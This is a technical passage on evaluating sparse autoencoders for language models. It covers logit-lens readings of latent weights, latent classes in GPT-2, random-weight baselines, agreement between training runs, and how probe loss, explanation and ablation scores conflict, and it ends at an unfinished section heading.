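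Ablation precision requires a target, however, and most latents have no known target. The experimenter has to take one from a labelled dataset, as in this experiment, or from an explanation of the latent, which may be wrong. Gao and colleagues' score needs no target, so it can be computed for every latent that fires. But it takes a lot of compute, because each ablation requires another run of the later layers. Testing every latent in an SAE with 32,768 latents on ten tokens each would take 327,680 such runs, plus a search through enough text to find ten activations of the rarest latents.

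## Reading logit effects from the weights without ablation

Researchers can also estimate a latent's effect on the logits from the weights alone. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its last activation vector into logits. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, one matrix multiplication replaces the 327,680 model runs of the ablation test. This gives only the direct effect, which is how much the logits would change if no later layer responded to the latent.

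### The calculation

The method comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The post applied the unembedding matrix to activation vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and showed that the resulting logits made sense. For a latent $j$ with decoder direction $d_j$, the calculation is

$$w_j = W_U\, d_j$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token, so $w_j$ contains one weight per token. Suppose a made-up model has three-entry activation vectors and a vocabulary of five tokens, and a latent's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0):

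| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 |
| puppy | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.7 |
| ran | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.1 |
| the | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| ) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | −0.1 |

The weight for "dog" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. When the latent's activation is 3, it adds 3.0 to the logit of "dog", 2.1 to that of "puppy" and very little to the others, so it promotes words for dogs. Dead latents, which never fire, also have weights, so the experimenter has to exclude them separately.

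### What the weights leave out

Before the unembedding, the model normalizes its last activation vector by dividing it by its overall size and multiplying each entry by a learned number. The learned numbers are the same for every text, so experimenters can fold them into $W_U$, as in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The divisor depends on the text, but at any one position it is the same for all tokens in the vocabulary, so dividing by it rescales the weights without changing their order.

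Omitting normalization often does little harm. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared logit-lens results with direct effects measured in the running model, with normalization included, and found that they differed mainly in magnitude. Gemma 2 also applies a softcap that compresses large logits. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore uses the weights to describe the shape of a latent's effect but does not compare the absolute sizes of effects across model families.

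Leaving out the later layers can matter much more. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains why for attention heads. A later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and cancellation can even give the direct and total effects opposite signs. A later MLP can also turn a vector with no direct effect on the right answer into one that promotes it. The same reasoning applies to latents, so reading effects from the weights is most reliable for SAEs near the output.

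### Why strong activations matter disproportionately

A latent's direct contribution to a logit is proportional to its activation, but its effect on probabilities is not. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For two tokens $A$ and $B$ with logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the total cancels:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\ell_A - \ell_B}$$

A latent with activation $z$ and weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ therefore multiplies this ratio by $e^{z(w_A - w_B)}$. In the example, the weight for "dog" is 1.0 higher than the weight for "the". An activation of 1 makes "dog" 2.7 times as likely relative to "the", while an activation of 5 makes it 148 times as likely.

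The probability itself cannot keep growing this fast. If a latent with a weight of 1 affects a single token that starts at a probability of 1%, an activation of 1 raises the probability to 2.7%, and an activation of 5 raises it to 60%. Normalization also slows the growth, because a strong latent makes the whole vector longer. If the latent's contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the vector and just as long, the divisor rises by 41%.

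This may help explain why weak activations are often hard to interpret. A latent that fires weakly on unrelated tokens can be an imprecise detector yet barely change the model's predictions there. But this argument holds only for direct effects. A weak activation of an early latent might have a large effect on later layers or none.

### Classes of latents in GPT-2 small

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, too many for anyone to read every weight of every latent, so researchers summarize the weights as a distribution. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this for neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They found prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons, which lower the logits of such a group. Both have high kurtosis, which here measures how strongly a few tokens dominate the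 weights. Skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, which gives their weights a high variance.

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked for similar classes among the latents of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. This is the layer that Gao and colleagues used for their ablations, although Bloom and Lin's SAE was of the older ReLU type. Most latents had roughly normal weights with some outliers, and the tokens with the highest weights were often related. The most negative weights usually made no sense. Bloom and Lin described four less typical classes:

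| Class | Distribution of weights | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, usually low standard deviation | A few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skew, standard deviation of 0.03–0.07 | Digits, words in capitals, particular verb forms |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skew, low kurtosis | Tokens with or without an initial space or capital letter |
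| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Possibly narrower versions of the partition groups |

Bloom and Lin were unsure where partition latents end and suppression latents begin. A calculation suggests that some may be the same kind of latent. Suppose a latent's weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 before 4 is added to the weight of every token in one group. If the group is the 17,122 tokens without an initial space, the skew is 0.47 and the excess kurtosis is −0.9. If it is the 33,135 tokens with an initial space, the excess kurtosis is the same but the skew is −0.47, which looks like suppression. For a latent that really suppresses a small group, such as one that subtracts 4 from the weights of the 1,691 digit tokens, the skew is −1.0 and the excess kurtosis is 2.9, closer to the values for Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons.

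The classes have no agreed boundaries. Bloom and Lin gave no exact thresholds and did not count the latents in each class. For neurons, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) set the threshold for prediction and suppression at an excess kurtosis of 231. A neuron with equal positive weight on 0.4% of the vocabulary and zero on the rest would have this value. Many of Bloom and Lin's prediction latents would probably fall below this threshold.

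Kurtosis also differs from the ablation score $S$ because it detects one very large weight among many small ones, whereas $S$ mostly reflects the small ones. In the earlier example with random output vectors, a latent that copied one token's vector scored almost as high on $S$ as a random direction, but its weights would have an excess kurtosis of about 11, compared with about 0 for a random direction.

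Bloom and Lin adapted a method from genetics to identify which group of tokens a latent affects. It ranks all tokens by weight and tests whether a chosen set, such as verbs ending in "-ing", is concentrated at one end. The test showed that one latent promoted capitalized tokens generally, although its highest weights had suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters after a space. The method works only for sets that the experimenter has thought of, and a high score can mislead. For example, a latent that seemed to promote boys' names also promoted titles such as "Mr", and appeared to fire on punctuation after male pronouns.

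Bloom and Lin plotted skew and kurtosis for every layer but interpreted them only for layer 8. Gurnee and colleagues described how neurons change with depth. In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

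### How many latents predict output tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, which first appeared in January 2026, estimates the share of such latents in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its researchers normalized each decoder direction before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. They counted a latent as predicting output tokens, or "semantic", if its weights met three conditions:

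1. The ten tokens with the highest weights have similar spellings. The measure is the number of single-character edits between two tokens, divided by the length of the longer one and subtracted from 1. "Trust" and "distrust" score 0.63.
2. The model's embedding vectors for these ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
3. The 100 highest weights, converted into probabilities, have low entropy, so a few tokens dominate.

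On average across layers, 24% of latents met all three conditions in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of the layer two thirds of the way through each model. Half of that layer's latents therefore meet each condition. An eighth would meet all three if the conditions were independent, and half would if the same latents met every condition. With thresholds at the 25th percentile, the average shares rise to 50%, 51% and 33%, and with thresholds at the 75th, they fall to 7–10%.

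The medians also make the models hard to compare, because the entropy threshold corresponds to about 1.7 equally likely tokens for Gemma-2-9B and about 18 for Llama. The spelling condition could also exclude a partition latent that has a large effect on the output, if its ten highest tokens have nothing in common except the lack of a space.

To check coherence, the researchers showed a language model the top five tokens of each latent in a large sample. The model agreed with their classification in about 91% of cases. However, the sample contained only latents that had met all three conditions or none, so it left out the difficult cases.

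In Gemma-2-9B and Llama, the researchers also ablated latents on the text that activated each most strongly. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8–7.1, depending on the layer, and removing its paired non-semantic latent changed that logit by only 0.02–0.13. Part of this large difference may come from activation strength, because the pairs were not matched on it. The semantic latent was at its strongest, while the other only had to be active, so the vector removed may have been much shorter for the non-semantic latent. The reported changes are absolute, so they do not show whether the latent raised or lowered the logit.

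### What the other latents do

The study looked for another role that latents might play in attention. An attention head compares a query vector at one token with key vectors at that and earlier tokens, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match the query. The researchers passed every decoder direction through the next layer's query and key weights and calculated how much attention each latent would give to every other. A latent counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, over 95% of its attention went to ten latents. It counted as a key hub if the ten latents that attended to it most gave it over 25% of their attention on average.

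| Model | Predicts output tokens | Query specialist | Key hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 40% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 54% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 10% | 1% |

The classes can overlap, because the attention tests covered all latents, including the semantic ones. Even without any overlap, about two thirds of the latents in Llama would belong to none of the classes. The study therefore shows that many latents have a possible role in attention, but does not establish what many others do. The simulated attention is also unrealistic, because every latent competes with the whole dictionary at once, while only a small fraction of latents are active on real text.

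Removing query specialists changed the predicted head's attention far more than removing the comparison latents did, although the two sets may again differ in activation strength. In both Gemma models, non-semantic latents tended to participate more strongly in attention than semantic ones in most layers, but the two groups overlapped substantially.

### What heavy-tailed and flat weights indicate

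Depth largely determines whether a latent has heavy-tailed weights. In Llama, the share of semantic latents rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Many early latents had encoder directions that matched the embeddings of particular input tokens. These latents seem to detect words in the text, and their flat output weights don't measure how well they do it.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a related result for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a module's output from its input. For features that do not depend on context, descriptions based on weights matched or outperformed those based on activations. For context-dependent features, the paper adds an analysis of how the model's components interact.

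Heavy tails in a latent's logit weights are ambiguous in an early layer of GPT-2 or Gemma. These models use the same token vectors for input and output, so a latent that detects a word can appear to predict it. Bloom and Lin encountered this problem with a latent that fires on girls' names and also has high weights for them. In both Gemma models, the share of semantic latents was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the output.

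Even in the last layer, a unit with flat logit weights can affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium whose logit weights had the lowest variance in the model, although its weight vectors were among the longest. Raising its activation increased the divisor in the final normalization, which shrank the differences between logits and made the prediction less certain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports similar neurons in LLaMA2 7B. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 medium changed the entropy of the predictions by over 3% but the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without normalization, ablating them hardly changed the loss at all.

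For a latent near the output, a heavy-tailed distribution of logit weights is good evidence that the latent promotes or suppresses particular tokens when it fires. A flat distribution is no evidence against a latent in an early or middle layer, because much of its effect may pass through attention and MLP modules that the calculation skips. Measuring that effect still requires running the model with and without the latent.

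## Comparing scores with random baselines and repeated training

An interpretability score of 0.90 is evidence of learned features only if a decomposition without learned features would score clearly lower. Researchers can test this by computing the same score for an SAE, or a language model, with random weights. They can also retrain an SAE from a different random initialization and check whether it learns the same latents, which requires no planted features or labels.

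### The logic of a null test

In a null test, the experimenter applies a metric to a case that lacks what the metric should detect. Suppose 95% of SAEs that have found real features reach a certain score, but 80% of SAEs with random directions reach it too. Reaching the score then multiplies the odds that an SAE has found real features by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. This would raise a probability of 50% to only 54%.

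Randomizing the weights of either the SAE or the language model tests whether a score depends on what that model has learned. The random baseline must also lack the features, because even a perfect metric would give a good score to a supposedly random SAE that can still learn some of them.

### SAEs with partly random weights

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE that keep some of their random starting weights:

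- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the decoder and the activation threshold. Chance therefore largely determines which inputs activate each latent.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Training changes both parts, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. After every step, the program moves any direction that has strayed further back to this limit.

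The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension, and trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

Besides explained variance, the researchers compared three scores. The interpretability score was a judge's accuracy at detecting which of 100 passages activated a given latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. In sparse probing, a simple classifier has to recognize a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most useful latent. In causal editing, the experimenter copies the values of selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still predict that its people speak French.

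The headline results look like near-ties. The baselines scored 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.85 for trained SAEs, 0.87 on interpretability compared with 0.90, 0.69 on sparse probing compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing compared with 0.72. However, these figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close on every metric. For BatchTopK SAEs with an $L_0$ of 160, the averages over three runs were:

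| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder in this table contains some information about the data, because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations and so point more often where activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance was only 0.430.

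Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison for plain TopK SAEs with $k$ = 160. They show the results in a chart without printed values and describe the partly random versions as competitive with the trained one, as they do for the other architectures.

They also tested whether the differences were statistically significant in two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining differences could easily be real but too small to detect.

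### What the near-ties prove

All three baselines receive some training, and they tend to score lower on a metric when the part of the SAE it depends on is random. Interpretability depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder, which leaves the encoder free to learn, nearly matched the fully trained SAEs. Causal editing also depends on the decoder, and freezing it completely lowered that score from 0.72 to 0.55.

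The drop in causal editing is larger than it looks, because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often it leaves the others alone, which would be about 1. In one configuration for Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder in the table exceeds 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

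The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on causal editing, but a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. Let $w$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

This direction satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a feature lies within the limit of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This calculation rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature, but it does not rule out a partial match.

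Their own test of stricter limits suggests that the learned part matters:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen, uniform directions) | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.720 |

At a limit of 0.95, a latent's cosine similarity with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction can be at most 0.31. Allowing even this little movement closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and fully trained decoders.

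Korznikov and colleagues interpret the same results as a sign of lazy training, in which small adjustments to nearly random directions lower the error without finding new directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.82 after a tenth of the training, close to its final 0.86, while the cosine similarities between the learned and starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. They suggest that the encoder mainly selects useful combinations from an almost random dictionary, but do not claim to have confirmed this.

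For sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance, so the best one can score well in almost any large dictionary. This fits the wider gap between the trained SAE and the baselines when the classifier uses five latents. The trained SAE's classifier then had an error rate of 15%, compared with 20% for the frozen decoder and 28% for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues use the five-latent results to answer the objection that SAEs may represent features through groups of latents. They consider the gap to the best baseline, 3–8% depending on the model and layer, too small to support that objection. But the frozen decoder's classifier made a third more errors than the trained SAE's, which is not a negligible difference.

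The near-ties are therefore good evidence that a high score does not prove an SAE has learned features, but much weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned none. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, with several random starts if possible, and report the gap for each metric separately.

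### SAEs trained on random transformers

An SAE can also learn successfully from an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension and $k$ = 32, and most were trained on 100 million tokens.

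For each model, the researchers compared the trained version with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

They then scored explanations of 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was larger for the smallest models. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results for the two models they checked. They also trained a deliberately poor SAE for Pythia-1B, with $k$ = 4 and only two latents per dimension. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but explanations of its latents scored about as well.

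A random transformer can produce explainable latents because it preserves information about its input. If a token's vector is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The features $z$ are the same, and only their directions change. In one untrained network, for example, a latent at layer 4 fired on the word "papers", and its explanation correctly named that word. The network gave the word a recognizable vector without having learned what papers are. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random layers may make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

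They looked for a measure that does separate the models, and found one in the variety of tokens that activate a latent. If $\pi(v)$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v)$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on, calculated from its most strongly activating examples, is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 2.08 for one that is equally active on eight. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, whereas in randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. But high entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the control's meaningless latents had high entropy too.

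Earlier studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap they measured between trained and random models narrowed in larger models, and that words are sparse in a way that useful chess concepts need not be. They claim only that average explanation scores may not reveal any extra structure SAEs find in trained transformers, and do not claim that there is none.

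### Agreement between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts should learn the same features if the data determine those features. Song and colleagues measure this agreement with the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (pairwise MCC), which uses the same formula as the MCC for planted features but replaces the planted directions with the decoder directions of a second SAE.

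Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens. TopK SAEs reached a pairwise MCC of about 0.80. Random directions could not score above about 0.15 in this setting, so the agreement is far above chance. The 0.80 figure is somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose each architecture's settings to maximize pairwise MCC.

An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a fairly similar counterpart, or that three quarters are identical and the rest match at only 0.2. How often a latent fires explains some of the variation. Latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, while those that fired on more than about 2.7% of tokens averaged 0.96. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above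 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

These results are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found in 2025 that as few as 30% of latents overlapped between runs. Some researchers concluded that an SAE offers one useful decomposition among many. Song and colleagues answer that such a decomposition is still more useful if its parts are stable, because researchers don't have to interpret them again after each run.

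They also offer a theorem as a reason to expect agreement. Suppose no two codes with at most $k$ active latents give the same activation. If the SAEs reconstruct a suitable set of activations exactly, their directions must be the same, apart from order, sign and length. But the theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations, which is about $10^{363}$ for 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64. Real SAEs also do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem shows that a unique solution is possible but does not guarantee that training finds it.

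### Which latents return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how consistently individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64, on a billion tokens per run. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A latent counts as returning in another run if that run has a latent whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%.

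| SAE | $L_0$ | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

This ranking contradicts the one from Song and colleagues, who found TopK and BatchTopK more consistent than ReLU SAEs. They used a different model, tuned each architecture separately and averaged over all latents, including the many very rare ones in their ReLU SAE. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so the two studies don't establish which architecture is most reproducible.

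With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them had much less effect on reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned a "substring" more often (39% compared with 11%), while explanations of stable ones more often described phrases.

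An unstable latent, one that does not reliably reappear when the SAE is retrained, can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane in every run but divided it differently among their latents. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run occupied much the same subspace as those of another, which supports the same explanation but does not prove it for every latent.

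Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which explanation scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although explanation scores could still be high.

The agreement between runs is also evidence about lazy training. If two latents learned the same feature but kept a cosine of 0.8 with their unrelated random starts, their directions would be $0.8w + 0.6f$ and $0.8w' + 0.6f$, with a cosine of only about 0.36. The TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and GPT-2 agreed far better than this, so many of their latents must have moved much further from their starts. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had more than four times as many latents and may have moved less. A pairwise MCC for those SAEs and their soft-frozen versions would help show whether they did.

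### Good scores before the features settle

Standard benchmark scores can level off long before the latents stop changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They tested ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but not plain TopK.

On Gemma-2-2B, the downstream loss was usually very close to the reference by 25 million activations. Sparse probing changed little with the amount of data, and interpretability was sometimes higher with less data. The latents converged much more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues matched encoder rows and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosines exceeded 0.7.

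| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | Activations | Both matchings agree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The middle column is the weaker test because both matchings can choose the same partner even if the two latents are only vaguely similar. In one such pair, with an average cosine below 0.2, one latent responded to the word "average" in mathematical text and the other to mathematical formatting. In a pair with an average cosine above 0.8, the latents from both SAEs responded to comparatives.

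The table may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

The runs with more data were probably also trained for longer. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. Longer training could therefore account for some of the improvement. Neither problem affects the main finding, that an SAE can score well while most of its latents differ from those of the reference.

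### Why stable features can still be wrong

Principal component analysis gives nearly the same directions on any two large samples, as long as the variances along those directions are clearly different, so its pairwise MCC would be close to 1. But principal components are always perpendicular, so they cannot match a set of overlapping features. Agreement between runs shows that the method and the data together determine the directions, but those directions may still not match the true features.

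SAE runs share an architecture, a loss and usually a value of $k$, so they can also share errors. In the earlier example with $k$ = 1, reconstruction error was lower when the latent for one feature included 0.6 of another feature, which was present on 60% of the first feature's inputs. Training would push every run on these data toward the same mixture. The latents from two runs could then have a cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.86 with the feature they should represent. Absorption can also recur across runs, because an L1 penalty favors the absorbing solution whatever the starting weights. The high stability of ReLU SAEs is therefore not evidence that they avoid absorption.

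Choosing $k$ for stability alone could make the latents worse. Gerasimov and colleagues found more stable latents at $k$ = 32 than at $k$ = 80, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in synthetic data that latents mix correlated features when $k$ is too small.

Disagreement between runs does not always mean that the learned directions are wrong. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The MCC with the planted features was 0.95, but the pairwise MCC between runs was 0.77 because different runs used their surplus latents differently.

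Pairwise MCC and the return rates of Gerasimov and colleagues also use only the decoder. Two runs could agree on a direction even if their latents fire on different tokens or both miss the same occurrences of a feature. Including the encoder in the comparison, as Ghosh and colleagues do, would expose many differences in firing but not mistakes that both runs make. Varying the training text, $k$ and the architecture would expose more of these shared mistakes, although a latent that recurs across all these changes could still result from an incentive common to every SAE.

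## Whether the measures agree with one another and with ground truth

Scores that all measure the quality of a decomposition should rank SAEs in roughly the same order. In GPT-2 small they often do not, because changing $k$ or the layer improves some scores and worsens others. Synthetic data can help settle these conflicts, since the experimenter knows which SAE is better. On such data, some popular benchmark scores fail to identify the better SAE.

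### Probe loss

Besides N2G explanations and ablation effects, Gao and colleagues measured whether an SAE has latents for properties that people already expect a language model to represent. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering questions such as whether a person is a journalist or whether a string is base64 code. For each task, they fitted a logistic classifier to every latent separately and recorded the lowest loss:

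$$\text{probe loss} = \min_{i,\,w,\,b} \; -E\left[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y) \log\left(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\right) \right]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns $w z_i + b$ into a probability. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, so minimizing it would favor wrong predictions.

On a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a classifier that ignores the latent has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Suppose a latent's value is 1 on 80% of the positive examples and 5% of the negative ones, and 0 on all others. The best classifier using this latent has a loss of 0.36. For GPT-4, single channels of the residual stream had an average loss of 0.600. SAE latents had a lower loss, which kept falling during training even though SAE training uses no labels. TopK SAEs generally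 had a lower probe loss than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity.

The classifier uses pre-activations, so its threshold need not match the TopK cutoff. A latent could therefore separate two classes well but rarely be among the $k$ largest, and so rarely contribute to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues caution that the score is noisy and relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

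### How width, k and layer change the scores

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and compared the three scores. They used SAEs with 32,768 latents and $k$ = 32 to test the effect of the layer.

| Change | Probe loss | N2G explanations | Ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents | Better | Better | Sparser |
| Larger $k$, up to about 256 | Better | Worse | Sparser |
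| $k$ = 512 | Worse | Good with 2,048 latents, because many are dense | Less sparse |
| Later layer | Better | Worse | Sparser |

All three scores favour wider SAEs, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wider SAE gives the classifier more latents to choose from and gives N2G more latents for particular words. Chance correlation with the labels explains only a small part of the advantage in probing. By a rough calculation, the best of 32,768 latents unrelated to a task with 1,000 examples would lower the loss by only about 0.01. But directions chosen without regard to the task can still carry information about it, which is why Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random decoders did fairly well at probing.

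The conflict over $k$ probably arises in large part because N2G can express only short token patterns. Many of the 61 tasks concern properties of a whole text or of the person it describes. A latent for favourable reviews would lower the probe loss, but no short token pattern could predict where it fires. If a larger $k$ produces more such latents, N2G scores fall even though the latents are no worse. Gao and colleagues also computed a second explanation score for 400 random latents per SAE. It showed no clear trend with $k$ or width, though it partly detected the SAEs with many dense latents.

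The same reasoning applies to the choice of layer. Later layers contain more abstract information, which suits the probing tasks but not N2G, and they are closer to the logits, which probably makes ablation effects sparser. Someone choosing a layer by probe loss and ablation sparsity alone would therefore pick the last one. Yet when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the last layer of GPT-2 small, the results seemed worse than at layer 8, so they used layer 8 for their other experiments.

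Reconstruction error cannot determine the choice of $k$ either, because it falls as $k$ rises. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 predicts that an SAE with 131,072 latents would have a normalized error of about 0.42 at $k$ = 32 and 0.34 at $k$ = 128. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions.

These results rule out $k$ = 512 for GPT-2 small, but they do not identify a best value below it. There is reason to choose a smaller $k$ for reading latents one by one and a larger one for detecting known concepts. A fair comparison of two training methods needs to match $k$ at each of a range of values, because even if both SAEs came from the same method, one with $k$ = 32 would probably beat one with $k$ = 128 on N2G and lose on the other two scores.

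### Testing benchmarks on SAEs of known quality

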